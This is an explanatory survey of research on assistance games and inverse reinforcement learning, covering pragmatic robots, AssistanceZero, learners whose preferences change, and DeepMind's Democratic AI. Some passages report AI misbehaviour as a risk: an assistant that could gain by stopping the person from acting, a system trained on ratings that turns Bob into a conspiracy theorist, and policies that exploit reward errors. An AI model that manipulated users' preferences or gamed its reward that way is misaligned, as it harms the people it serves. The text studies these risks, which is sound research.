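A *pragmatic* robot assumes that the person chooses actions partly for what they tell the robot. Someone who wanted the tall shape would put their block on top, since that leaves no doubt. If the person puts the block at the side instead, the robot infers that they want the wide shape and completes it, whatever it believed at first.

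### When the robot is wrong about being taught

The pragmatic robot's inference fails if the person isn't teaching. In the block example with b = 0.2, where one person in five really does want the wide shape, the pairs build the right shape this often:

| | Person acts as if alone | Person teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic robot | 60% | 100% |

The pragmatic robot does worse with people who act as if they were alone, because half of those who want the tall shape put their block at the side, which the robot interprets as a signal that they want the wide one.

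Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that one ranking of robot-person pairs holds in every game where the two players share a payoff. A pragmatic robot does at least as well with a teacher as a literal robot does, because its policy is by definition the best response to teaching. A literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who acts alone, because a teacher adjusts to that robot and does no worse as a result. A literal robot also does at least as well as a pragmatic one with someone who acts alone, because its policy is the best response to that person. Mistaking a teacher for someone acting alone is therefore never worse than the opposite mistake.

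They tested the ranking on demonstrations by 60 people from an earlier experiment. Participants crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points per tile, so there were eight possible reward functions. Each point was worth two cents. One group earned points only for their own path. The other group was told that someone else would study their path before crossing a different grid, and that this learner's points would be added to their own as a bonus. Many in this second group visited several safe colours or looped over safe tiles to show the learner which colours were safe.

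As predicted, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with people who were teaching, though not significantly. This contradicts the theorem's ranking, so real teachers must differ from the model of teaching. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic robot did better. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the participants asked to teach. Simulating that mixture lowered the pragmatic robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot's. The pragmatic robot would still have done better at 90%, so other differences between people and the model must explain the rest of its shortfall.

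Milli and Dragan gave the robot a mixture of the two models, which predicted the teachers' paths much better but did not improve the robot's inferences either. They explain that a model can predict well by correctly estimating how often people take actions that would reveal their goal anyway, whereas inference depends on the actions that several goals have in common. In their worked example, one model assigned nine observations four times the likelihood that the other did, but assigned the true goals a lower probability.

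Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control even if its model of them is wrong, because its behaviour depends more on what they do. In the block example, someone who discovers how the pragmatic robot reacts can get either shape, while someone facing the literal robot can never get the wide one. Their evidence comes from calculation, not from trials with people. Milli and Dragan's participants never saw a robot respond to them, so they could not learn how it would interpret their actions. The literal assumption looks safer for a single demonstration by a stranger, but the argument about control seems stronger for a household robot that someone uses every day. No one has yet tested the argument in that setting.

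### Choosing the environment the person acts in

A robot that shares a task can also make the person's behaviour more informative. Observing someone in new environments helps to narrow down their reward function, and in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022), the robot creates these environments itself. At the start of each episode it commits to a policy π¹, which the person sees before choosing their own. For the person, the robot's policy is then part of the environment. If the person takes action b, the probability of each next state is

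P_π¹(s′ | s, b) = Σ π¹(a | s) P(s′ | s, a, b), summed over the robot's actions a

If the robot is going to keep the pantry locked, the person is in effect cooking in a kitchen without one. Each response the person gives adds another set of Ng and Russell's inequalities, narrowing the feasible reward set to the functions that satisfy all of them.

The main theorem says how far it can shrink. Suppose that the person responds optimally, that rewards depend only on the state, and that the robot's policies can produce any transition probabilities at all. Then the robot has a policy for which the person's response fits only the true reward function and its harmless variants, which multiply every reward by the same positive number or add the same constant to each. (A reward function that is the same everywhere still fits, as it always does.)

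One environment can reveal so much because it can contain finely balanced choices. If someone is exactly indifferent between a guaranteed cup of milk and a 60% chance of tea with a 40% chance of nothing, then milk is worth 0.6 as much to them as tea. But the robot has to know the answer already to set the odds at 60%, so the theorem is more useful for checking a guess than for making one. Kleine Büning and colleagues show that, under the same assumptions, one episode is enough to check any proposed reward function.

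Their algorithm picks a random reward function from the feasible set, plays the robot's half of the joint policy that would be best for that function, and adds the inequalities from the person's response. They prove that the average *regret*, the reward lost per episode compared with the best the robot could do, converges to zero. The proof assumes that the person's response can rule out every reward function that would lead the pair to play badly. It does not establish how many episodes convergence takes.

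The first experiments used a 7 × 7 maze with three hidden rewards, worth 1, 2 and 3. The simulated person could see the rewards and moved a cart, while the robot could unlock two of the four doors around it at each step. Within a few episodes, the robot lost much less reward than one that applied standard IRL only to the person's response to its first policy. The same happened in random environments with 200 states. In a harder version, the partner was noisily rational with an unknown β, and the robot saw only the path the partner took, not the whole policy. More paths through the same maze improved the robot's estimates, but paths through new mazes improved them much more. All the partners were simulated, and each result averages only 5 or 10 runs.

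A robot has less power in a real kitchen than in a maze full of locked doors. The robot in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* looks for actions that are unlikely to do harm if its current guess is wrong and likely to lead the person to reveal their goal. If the meal could be salad or stew, it fetches ingredients and utensils that both need. The person then has to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan, which shows the robot which dish to help with. *MindZero* (2026) points out that, in a similar building task, a helper has little left to do if it waits until it is certain, but if it guesses wrong too early, it works towards the wrong goal and has to change course later.

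### Why exact solutions are expensive

The coordinator's POMDP has few hidden states but a huge number of actions. With 4 human actions and 10 possible preferences, the coordinator must choose among 4¹⁰ (about a million) lists of instructions at every step. With 20 preferences, there are about a trillion. The coordinator must also plan for every belief the robot might hold, and with 10 preferences a belief consists of 9 independent numbers.

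Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation needed by an exponential factor by using the fact that the person has full information. Their method also works for people who are not perfectly rational. In the larger games it could solve, teaching emerged by itself, and the robot did better when it interpreted the person's actions as teaching. Planning over beliefs was still too slow for a robot to do while working.

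Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid this difficulty in games where each possible goal has its own action that reveals it and the person loses no reward by signalling. One round of reasoning about the other player then solves the whole game, in time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. The block game meets both conditions. But such games can have no more goals than actions, which rules out most tasks with complicated preferences.

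In other games, efficient algorithms have to settle for less than the best. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a repeated game in which the person acts once per round and the assistant then responds once. With N preferences, M_H human actions and M_A assistant actions, the number of policy pairs is

M_H^N × M_A^(M_H)

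With 10 possible preferences and 4 actions for each player, there are already about 268 million pairs of policies. Polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the reward that the best fixed pair would have earned. Over T rounds, the shortfall below that 63% grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the two players share a codebook from the start, the total shortfall grows only roughly as √T. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

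The 63% limit is for the worst case, so a particular game may be much easier. A more practical weakness of the guarantee is that the person must follow a prescribed learning algorithm too. The guarantee does allow the person's preferences to change from round to round, as long as the changes do not depend on what the assistant does.

### AssistanceZero and a game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Until 2025, researchers had solved assistance games only with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. An assistant helps a person build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations. The person sees a blueprint, while the assistant sees only the blocks and the person's actions. Each player has over 20,000 possible actions, although only a few are valid at any moment. The reward is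 1 for placing or breaking a block correctly and −1 for doing so incorrectly.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular reinforcement learning algorithm that learns directly from rewards. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most of its blocks were wrong and its reward also depended on what the person did, so the clearest signal in the data was to stop building. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant may gain by stopping the person from acting and doing the work itself.

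AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, an algorithm that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. In chess, the program knows what each move does. Here, the next state depends on the person's next action, and the reward depends on the hidden blueprint. AssistanceZero therefore trains one network, which takes the history of the game as input, to produce four outputs:

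- the assistant's next action
- the value of the current situation
- the person's next action
- the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house

The search samples the person's actions from the third output and calculates expected rewards from the fourth. After each batch of games, training moves the first output towards the action the search ranked highest and adjusts the other outputs to better match what happened in the games.

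The method can handle 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals because the network's fourth output assigns a probability to each of 10 block types at each of 1,100 locations (11,000 numbers), rather than to each whole house. This loses information about which blocks go together, but the reward is a sum over locations, so the separate probabilities are enough to calculate the expected reward of placing a block. The number of goals therefore overstates how hard the inference is. Inference might be much harder, even with far fewer goals, in a task where the value of one choice depended heavily on the others.

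AssistanceZero also simplifies the human side of the game. It learns a best response to a fixed model of the person, which does not adjust to the assistant or work out how to teach it. The choice of model mattered a lot. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions, with a human helper in half of the sessions, and compared eight models. Models that built houses by maximising reward, including one that approximates noisily rational choice, predicted people's actions badly and built much faster than people do. Models that imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly, completing about 41% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people. The best compromise, which used the imitation model to guide a search for rewarding actions, completed 75%. Assistants trained with this kind of model also worked best with the other models, while those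 trained with reward-maximising models did worst.

The table shows results for simulated people building houses that the assistants had not seen in training. Like an autocomplete tool, the pretrained assistant predicts what a person will do next. The fine-tuned assistant also learned to imitate a human helper.

| Simulated person | Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Built by assistant |
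|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation only | Best PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation only | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation and search | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation and search | Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation and search | Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation and search | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

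After a practice round, sixteen study participants each built the same house four times, in random order: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human helper. They did not know which assistant they had. On a 1 to 5 scale for helpfulness, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1, the fine-tuned assistant 1.7, and the human 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05). Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others that were wrong for the same reason.

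This is good evidence that a machine can act usefully while it is still unsure of a complicated goal. The comparison with fine-tuning is weaker, because the fine-tuned assistant had only about nine sessions of human help to imitate, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not test full reinforcement learning from human feedback. The participants also worked from an assigned blueprint, so the study tested whether the assistant could infer a goal given to the person, which is easier than inferring a preference the person may never have put into words.

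### Assistance games in conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues suggested that language models could also play assistance games, with messages as actions and task descriptions as goals. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built such a game without training a new model to play it. Exact planning is infeasible when a goal can be anything a person can say, and existing solvers do not work with free text. Their assistant instead asks a language model for a small set of weighted guesses about what the user wants. It simulates how the user would answer a question under each guess and asks the question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user.

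Suppose an assistant is 60% sure that a user wants tea rather than coffee. The right drink is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking a question reduces the value by 0.2. Making tea at once is worth 0.6, while asking first is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the assistant should ask. But if the user can exchange a wrong drink for the right one, which also reduces the value by 0.2, making tea at once is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, so the assistant should do that instead. Similarly, the assistant of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues often gained nothing by asking first when users could easily correct its answers.

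In a test on household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also beat an assistant that always asked by around 6 percentage points. General-purpose reasoning models were worse at judging when to ask, and they asked less as their reasoning effort increased.

Language models played the users in these tests. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made the test somewhat more realistic by giving the assistant a different model of the user from the one that simulated the user. But results from *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) suggest caution about simulated users in general. Assistants improved when they trained with a larger simulator that had learned to imitate users. They did not improve significantly with a larger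 model that only role-played a user, perhaps because it wrote more fluently without behaving more like a real person.

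## When the person is also changing

Standard IRL assumes that the person has a fixed policy and a fixed reward function. If someone who has made coffee every morning for a month starts making tea, they may still be finding out which they like. They may like coffee as much as ever but have given up on it because the robot is always washing the coffee pot. Or they may have come to prefer tea. The robot should respond differently in each case, even though it has observed the same choices.

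### People who are still learning

An observer who assumes the person is an expert will mistake a beginner's errors for preferences. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) models the person as a learner with two rules. One turns their current beliefs about the task into a policy, and the other updates those beliefs after each attempt. For every candidate reward function, the observer works out what someone with those rewards would have learned so far, and how likely they would be to do what the person did next. The method is otherwise the same as Bayesian IRL, but the predicted policy changes from one attempt to the next.

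Their smallest example amounts to a vending machine with two buttons. One button usually gives an apple and the other a banana, but with probability ε the machine gives the wrong fruit. Suppose the person's favourite fruit is worth 1, the other is worth −1, and β = 1. Someone who knows the odds presses the button for their favourite 88% of the time if ε = 0, 60% if ε = 0.4, and 50% if ε = 0.5, when the buttons make no difference. A learner has no opinion at first, so their first press reveals nothing. But if an apple comes out and they take that result at face value, they press the same button again 73% of the time if they prefer apples and 27% if they prefer bananas, whatever ε is. Over two presses, the expert therefore reveals more than the learner when the buttons are reliable, but less when they are unreliable. At ε = 0.5, the learner's choices reveal their preference only because they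 wrongly think the button matters.

A learner's behaviour can reveal differences between reward functions that are due to potential shaping, which an expert's behaviour never does. Shaping adds the same amount to the value of every action in a given state, but a beginner who has tried only one action has experienced the addition only for that action, and this affects what they try next. Giles and Chan built a task with four reward functions that differed only by shaping. With β = 5, the observer became practically certain which one was correct after watching a learner.

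On a 5 × 5 grid with 25 possible reward functions, learners revealed more than experts when both chose carelessly (β = 2) and less when both chose carefully (β = 10). An observer that mistook a learner for an expert, or the reverse, gave the true reward function barely more than its initial 4% probability, even after 181 attempts. An observer with a roughly correct model of learning did much better, giving the true function at least 20% for one learner under most of the settings Giles and Chan tried. Inferences from the earliest attempts were the worst, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them. All the learners were simulated, and people may learn differently.

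Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, use the improvement itself as evidence. They assume that the person replaces an old policy π₁ with a new one, π₂, which is a noisily rational response to the values of actions under π₁. The reward function then follows from one such step:

r(s, a) = α log π₂(a | s) + αγ Σ P(s′ | s, a) KL(π₁ ‖ π₂ in s′)

Here α is 1/β, and KL measures how much the person's behaviour in the next state changed between the two policies. The recovered reward is correct up to potential shaping. Cao and colleagues found the same ambiguity for an expert who is no longer learning, so an observer who knows both policies exactly can learn as much about the reward from a beginner as from an expert.

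In a small grid world used by Jacq and colleagues, a learner who had improved once from random behaviour scored 0.72. An observer that inferred the reward function from this step and then optimised it scored 5.68, the maximum. When the observer saw only 1,000 recorded moves per update, it still beat three of four types of learner and roughly matched the fourth. The researchers then used simulated robots, on a scale where the learner's first observed policy scored 0 and its last scored 1. The observer scored 1.54, 1.40 and 1.53 on three tasks, but −0.99 with a hopping robot. That robot often fell over early in training, and the observer may have inferred that falling was rewarding.

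*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) uses the same setting and looks for the reward function that explains each update of the learner's policy. These learners were all programs that improved steadily, whereas a person may get tired or bored.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider an observer who knows only that the learner's average regret shrinks to zero. The observer can eventually identify a best action by predicting that the person will repeat their last one, but cannot tell how much the person likes the alternatives. For example, someone who always orders tea may strongly prefer it or may like every drink equally.

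An observer can estimate the rewards from how often the person chooses each action if the person is noisily rational, β is known, and the person's own reward estimates converge to the truth. If the person's average error shrinks as 1/√T over T choices, the observer's shrinks at nearly the same rate. The evidence about each option comes from the person trying it, so a quick learner who soon settles on one option may leave little evidence about the others.

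### Helping someone who is learning

A robot can also help the person find out what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a person who faces several options with unknown payoffs, like a row of slot machines. In each round they request a machine, and the robot plays that one or another. The person sees the payoff, but the robot sees only the requests.

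The people who learn best alone are not always the easiest to help. Someone who stays with a machine after a win and switches after a loss does badly alone, because they abandon even the best machine whenever it fails to pay. But the robot can infer every payoff from their requests and play the best known strategy on their behalf. In simulations with four machines and 50 rounds, this pair had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. Across 12 variants of the learning strategies, pairs tended to have lower regret when the learner's early requests revealed more about the best machine (r = −0.82).

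When the robot assumed that the person already knew the payoffs, it did more harm than good for four of the five learning strategies. Chan and colleagues also prove that such a pair can get stuck on a worse option. Suppose someone's first cup of green tea comes from a stale packet, and they ask for black tea after that. A robot that always makes the most requested tea will never make green tea again, so the person never discovers that they would prefer fresh green tea. Their requests then look like a strong preference for black tea. A robot that models the person's learning would occasionally offer green tea. In a version of the game where the robot could act before the person, it learned to try all the machines, watch what the person requested, and then play the best one.

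### A route that the robot blocks

The robot can also make someone appear to have a preference they don't have, even when that person has nothing left to learn about the task. Suppose a person can walk from the kitchen to the dining table through a passage in 10 seconds or through a hall in 14. They care only about time and are noisily rational with β = 0.5 per second, so they use the passage 88% of the time. Then the robot starts unloading the dishwasher, and on 80% of trips it blocks the passage and makes the person wait another 10 seconds. The passage now takes 18 seconds on average, so the person uses the hall 88% of the time.

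A robot that leaves itself out of its model of the house still expects the passage to take 10 seconds. It can explain the person's choices only by a dislike of the passage, worth d seconds. The log-odds of choosing the passage are now −2, so

0.5 × (14 − 10 − d) = −2, which gives d = 8

If the robot then plans around this supposed dislike, the best place for it to work is the passage, which the person seems to have little use for. The robot now blocks the passage on every trip, which raises the time to 20 seconds. The person then uses the passage less than 5% of the time, and the inferred dislike rises to 10 seconds. More observations make this estimate more precise but do not correct the error.

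This can be fixed by treating the robot's policy as part of the person's environment, as Kleine Büning and colleagues do. With that change, a passage that takes 18 seconds explains the person's choices perfectly and gives d = 0. Jacq and colleagues included a similar case in their grid, where learners avoided the middle cell because of how the grid worked, not because of the cell's reward. Their method recovered the true rewards, but the observer knew how the grid worked, and the grid did not change in response to the observer's conclusions.

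Even a robot that accounts for its own policy can misread a person who hasn't noticed that the policy changed. Suppose the robot stops blocking the passage, but the person has given up checking and still walks through the hall. The robot now expects them to use the passage 88% of the time, sees them use it 12% of the time, and again infers a dislike of 8 seconds. To avoid this, it has to model what the person believes about it. It could also clear the passage in full view of the person and wait. If they go back to using the passage, they probably never disliked it, but if they don't, the cause may be either habit or dislike. The same caution applies to Democratic AI, where players' behaviour shifted across training rounds.

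### When the preferences themselves change

Even perfect inference leaves a problem if the machine can change what the person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this as a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. The person has a reward function R_θ, where θ stands for everything that affects their judgement, including beliefs and emotions. An action a can change both the state s and θ, and P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that they become s′ and θ′.

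In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing, which we can score as 0. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. After N exposures the total is −100 + 100(N − 1), which is positive from the third exposure. A system trained to maximise Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him, even though nobody intended it. They argue that recommender systems trained on clicks have a similar objective. Their analysis assumes the system already knows all of Bob's possible reward functions and how its actions change them, so better IRL would not remove the incentive to convert him.

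Keeping to Bob's original preferences would protect him here. But if he started out as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would keep him one, and would convert him back if he lost interest. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that follows his initial wishes makes him a poet and keeps him miserable. They compare eight objectives and find a weakness in each:

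| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards converting Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Rewards any influence that wins approval by then |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences or make Derek miserable |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping them change for the better |
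| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | May permit little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Less capable, and still rewards clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One reward function chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every possible version of the person | Often permits only doing nothing |

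A shorter planning horizon helps with Bob, because a system that plans only two steps ahead gains nothing by converting him. It makes the clickbait problem worse, because the clicks come immediately and the loss of trust comes later.

The mathematics also cannot be used to tell which influence is good. If we replace the conspiracy theories with exercise that Bob hates until he gets fit, the numbers stay the same, but many people would now want the system to go ahead. ParetoUD avoids this judgement by requiring that every possible version of the person does at least as well as if the system had done nothing. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects that doing nothing always passes this test, so in practice the rule would probably often recommend doing nothing. The paper instead proposes governing how AI systems influence preferences, since any system that people use will inevitably do so. *AI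 Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the concern to personalised assistants, which can become steadily less aligned with a user if they keep serving that user's past preferences.

Carroll and colleagues prove by example that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often each would fail with real people. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whether the earlier or later self's preferences count.

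### Learning rewards without interaction

A different response is to keep the machine's behaviour out of reward learning altogether. In *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) object that in adversarial IRL and many other methods, the reward function and the machine's policy train each other in an unstable co-adaptation loop. If the policy never explores part of a task, the reward function does not learn the value of that part, and the policy may settle into a narrow range of behaviour or exploit errors in the reward. This loop involves two parts of the machine, so stabilising it would not by itself correct the mistake about the passage.

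One proposal is to learn the reward function from a fixed set of expert data before using that function to train any policy. A model scores how closely a situation resembles the data, and a separate, adjustable function turns the score into a reward. Automated testers then search for situations where the reward is wrong, a human expert reviews what they find, and developers correct the reward function and test it again. People could then inspect and edit the reward function, and reuse it with other machines.

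This is a proposal without experiments, published in a track for speculative ideas at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems. Malomgré and Simoens illustrate it with a toy three-dimensional world in which an audit finds and corrects a patch of misplaced reward. They also cite their earlier model, which learned a signal for safe exploration from unlabelled data. They rely on other researchers' work for the claim that the loop is unstable.

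The separation would remove a policy's incentive to change the data behind its own reward during training. But with a fixed record, the robot cannot gather evidence by asking a question, offering fresh green tea, or clearing the passage to see what happens. The score also measures resemblance to the data rather than preference. If the recordings come from the house with the blocked passage, walking through the hall gets a high reward, and an auditor would have to know about the dishwasher to see why that is wrong. Malomgré and Simoens plan to keep updating the reward function, but if the new data come from people who live with the machine, those people will already have adapted to it.

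## Democratic AI: training a system to win people's votes

In Democratic AI, the machine makes rules that people adapt to and then vote on. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used this method at DeepMind to train a system that designs a *mechanism*, a rule that turns people's actions into outcomes for them. Their mechanism divided a common fund among the people who had paid into it. Groups played a game under this mechanism and under a rival one, then voted for the one they wanted to play under again. The researchers trained the system solely to win as many of these votes as possible.

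### The investment game

The game has four players and ten rounds. At the start of each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same amount, which can be 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins. These endowments stay the same throughout the game. For example, (10, 4, 4, 4) means a game in which the three poorer players receive 4 coins each. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into the fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and the mechanism divides all of it among the players. A player earns the coins they kept plus their payout.

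The group as a whole earns most if everyone contributes everything, but whether contributing pays for one player depends on the mechanism. Koster and colleagues used three simple rules as rivals:

- *Strict egalitarian* gives everyone an equal share.
- *Libertarian* gives each player 1.6 times what they contributed.
- *Liberal egalitarian* shares the fund in proportion to the fraction of their endowment that each player contributed.

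Suppose that in a (10, 4, 4, 4) game the richer player contributes 5 coins and each of the others contributes all 4 of theirs. The fund receives 17 coins and grows to 27.2.

| Mechanism | Richer player's payout | Each poorer player's payout | Richer player's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 | 11.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 | 13.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 | 8.9 |

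Under the strict egalitarian rule, a player gets back 0.4 coins for each coin they contribute, so everyone does better by keeping their coins and sharing in what the others contribute. Under the libertarian rule, a player gets back 1.6 coins for each coin, so players do best by contributing everything, but the gap between rich and poor widens. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player ends up with 8.9 coins, less than the 10 they would have had by keeping everything. If that player stops contributing, each poorer player's payout falls from 7.8 to 6.4 coins.

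The 756 people who played under these rules behaved much as expected from the arithmetic. Contributions fell over the ten rounds under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players quickly learned to contribute, while the richer players' contributions stayed flat and were lower when the other players in their group were poorer. A popular mechanism therefore has to favour the poorer players, who have three of the four votes, without discouraging the player with the most to invest from contributing.

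### Virtual players and simulated votes

Koster and colleagues trained the mechanism on *virtual players*, neural networks that imitate how people play, because training took about ten million games and a session with real people lasted 20 to 30 minutes. Each network is recurrent, so it carries information from one round to the next. After each round, it receives every player's endowment, contribution, contribution as a fraction of endowment, and payout. It then assigns a probability to each possible contribution in the next round, from 0 to 10 coins. The researchers trained the networks to raise the probability of the contributions that about 4,000 pilot participants had made. They tuned the networks by checking their predictions against the play of 384 other people.

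The pilot data covered some situations better than others. According to the supplement to Koster and colleagues' preprint, only 322 of the 4,809 recorded games used the most unequal endowments, (10, 2, 2, 2), and the training data did not include the (10, 6, 6, 6) and (10, 8, 8, 8) conditions. The virtual players also had to respond to payouts that no real player had experienced, because the mechanism kept changing as it trained.

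The virtual players voted by a formula. In the pilots, the best predictor of a person's vote was their *relative payout*, which is their payout divided by their endowment. Let D be a player's relative payout under mechanism A, added up over the ten rounds, minus the same sum under mechanism B. Then

P(vote for A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 × D))

If D is 0.5, this gives 1 / (1 + exp(−0.7)), or about 67%. A player with an endowment of 4 reaches that probability if A pays them 2 coins more than B over the whole game, while a player with an endowment of 10 needs 5 coins more. Winning a poorer player's vote therefore takes fewer coins. Two extra coins give an 80% chance of a vote from a player with an endowment of 2, but only a 57% chance from a player with 10.

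### Training the mechanism

The mechanism is a *graph network*, a neural network that treats the players as linked points and applies the same calculation to each, so the way players are numbered does not affect their shares. It takes in every player's endowment, contribution and fraction contributed in the current round, and outputs four shares that add up to 1. Koster and colleagues gave it no memory of earlier rounds so that the finished policy would be simple enough to draw as a surface showing the richer player's share for each combination of contributions.

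To find a strong opponent to train against, the researchers defined a family of rules with two adjustable settings. One sets how much a player's payout depends on their own contribution rather than the others'. The other sets whether contributions count in coins or as fractions of the endowment. The three named rules all belong to this family. In simulated elections among virtual players, the liberal egalitarian rule beat every other rule they entered, although it won only 53.3% of the votes against the libertarian rule.

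Each training step simulated 512 games under the mechanism and 512 under the liberal egalitarian rule, then paired them to produce 2,048 votes. The method was policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts a network in whichever direction raises its expected score. A change in the shares can affect votes in two ways. It changes what players receive now, and it changes what they contribute later. The first effect has an exact derivative, but the second does not, because players contribute whole coins. The training objective therefore has two terms:

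S = J + [J] × Σ log p(contribution), summed over all players and rounds 2 to 10

J is the expected number of votes, and the square brackets mean that training treats the J inside them as a constant. The first term covers the direct effect. The second term moves the mechanism towards payouts that lead virtual players to make the contributions seen in games with more votes than average. Round 1 drops out because players make their first contribution before they receive any payout.

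The second term lets the system avoid the mistake of the robot that blocked the passage and then inferred that people disliked it, because the simulation includes how players respond to the mechanism's own decisions. Koster and colleagues stopped training the network after 10,000 steps and tested it on new people. They used the new data to improve the virtual players and repeated the process until they had the mechanism they entered in the elections described below.

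### The elections

Each group first played ten practice rounds with equal shares, then ten rounds under "referee A" and ten under "referee B", one of which was the trained mechanism. Nobody told the players what rule either referee followed, so they had to learn it from their payouts. They then voted for a referee and played four more rounds for extra money. Each referee's chance of being used in these rounds equalled its share of the four votes. Each vote therefore shifted the chance by 25 percentage points however the others voted, and nobody could gain by voting for the referee they liked less.

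The table shows the share of votes the trained mechanism won against each rival. The last two columns leave out games with equal endowments and are derived from the counts in Koster and colleagues' figures.

| Rival | All votes | Poorer players | Richer players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% | 72% | 44% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% | 77% | 22% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% | 50% | 56% |
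| Mechanism trained on simulated rational players | 57.2% | 56% | 71% |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% | 69% | 45% |

The vote counts differ slightly between the published text, the figures and the preprint, but most of the differences are too small to matter. For example, the vote share against human referees is 62.4% in the published text, 63.0% (138 of 219 votes) in the figure, and 63.3% in the preprint.

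The mechanism's 54.5% vote share against the liberal egalitarian rule needs the most careful interpretation, because most of its winning margin came from games with no inequality to correct. It won 64.5% of the votes when endowments were equal, but only about 52% across the four unequal conditions together. When endowments are equal, the liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules are identical, because contributing equal fractions means contributing equal numbers of coins, and the mechanism did about as well against one as against the other.

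Koster and colleagues found no reliable difference between the trained mechanism and the liberal egalitarian rule in the two most unequal conditions, where the trained mechanism won 47.4% of the votes, and they concluded that the rule was an equally good alternative there. The rule may have been better, but their published test was one-tailed, so it could detect only a win for the trained mechanism. In (10, 2, 2, 2) games, the trained mechanism won 46.0% of the votes according to the figure and 43.5% according to the preprint, and only 41% of the poorer players voted for it.

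The simulated votes had not predicted this pattern. According to the preprint's supplement, virtual players gave the mechanism between 51.0% and 51.9% of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule in every condition. Its share among real people ranged from 46.0% to 64.5%. The simulation was still good enough to produce a mechanism that won overall.

For the contest with human referees, the researchers recruited 61 former players, trained them for up to an hour on virtual players, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. The referees then divided the fund for 244 new players in (10, 4, 4, 4) games. The researchers delayed the mechanism's decisions to roughly match human speed, so that players would not prefer it just for being quick. Unlike the mechanism, the referees could remember earlier rounds, but they adjusted payouts less to what players had contributed than it did. They were less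 willing to give the richer player a low payout, and they gave too little to poorer players who had contributed most of what they had.

This was a demanding test, but the referees had much less practice than the system, having trained on only three full games and one short one. The result shows that the system designed a more popular mechanism than people could improvise after an hour, but not how well economists would have done with the same simulator and several weeks.

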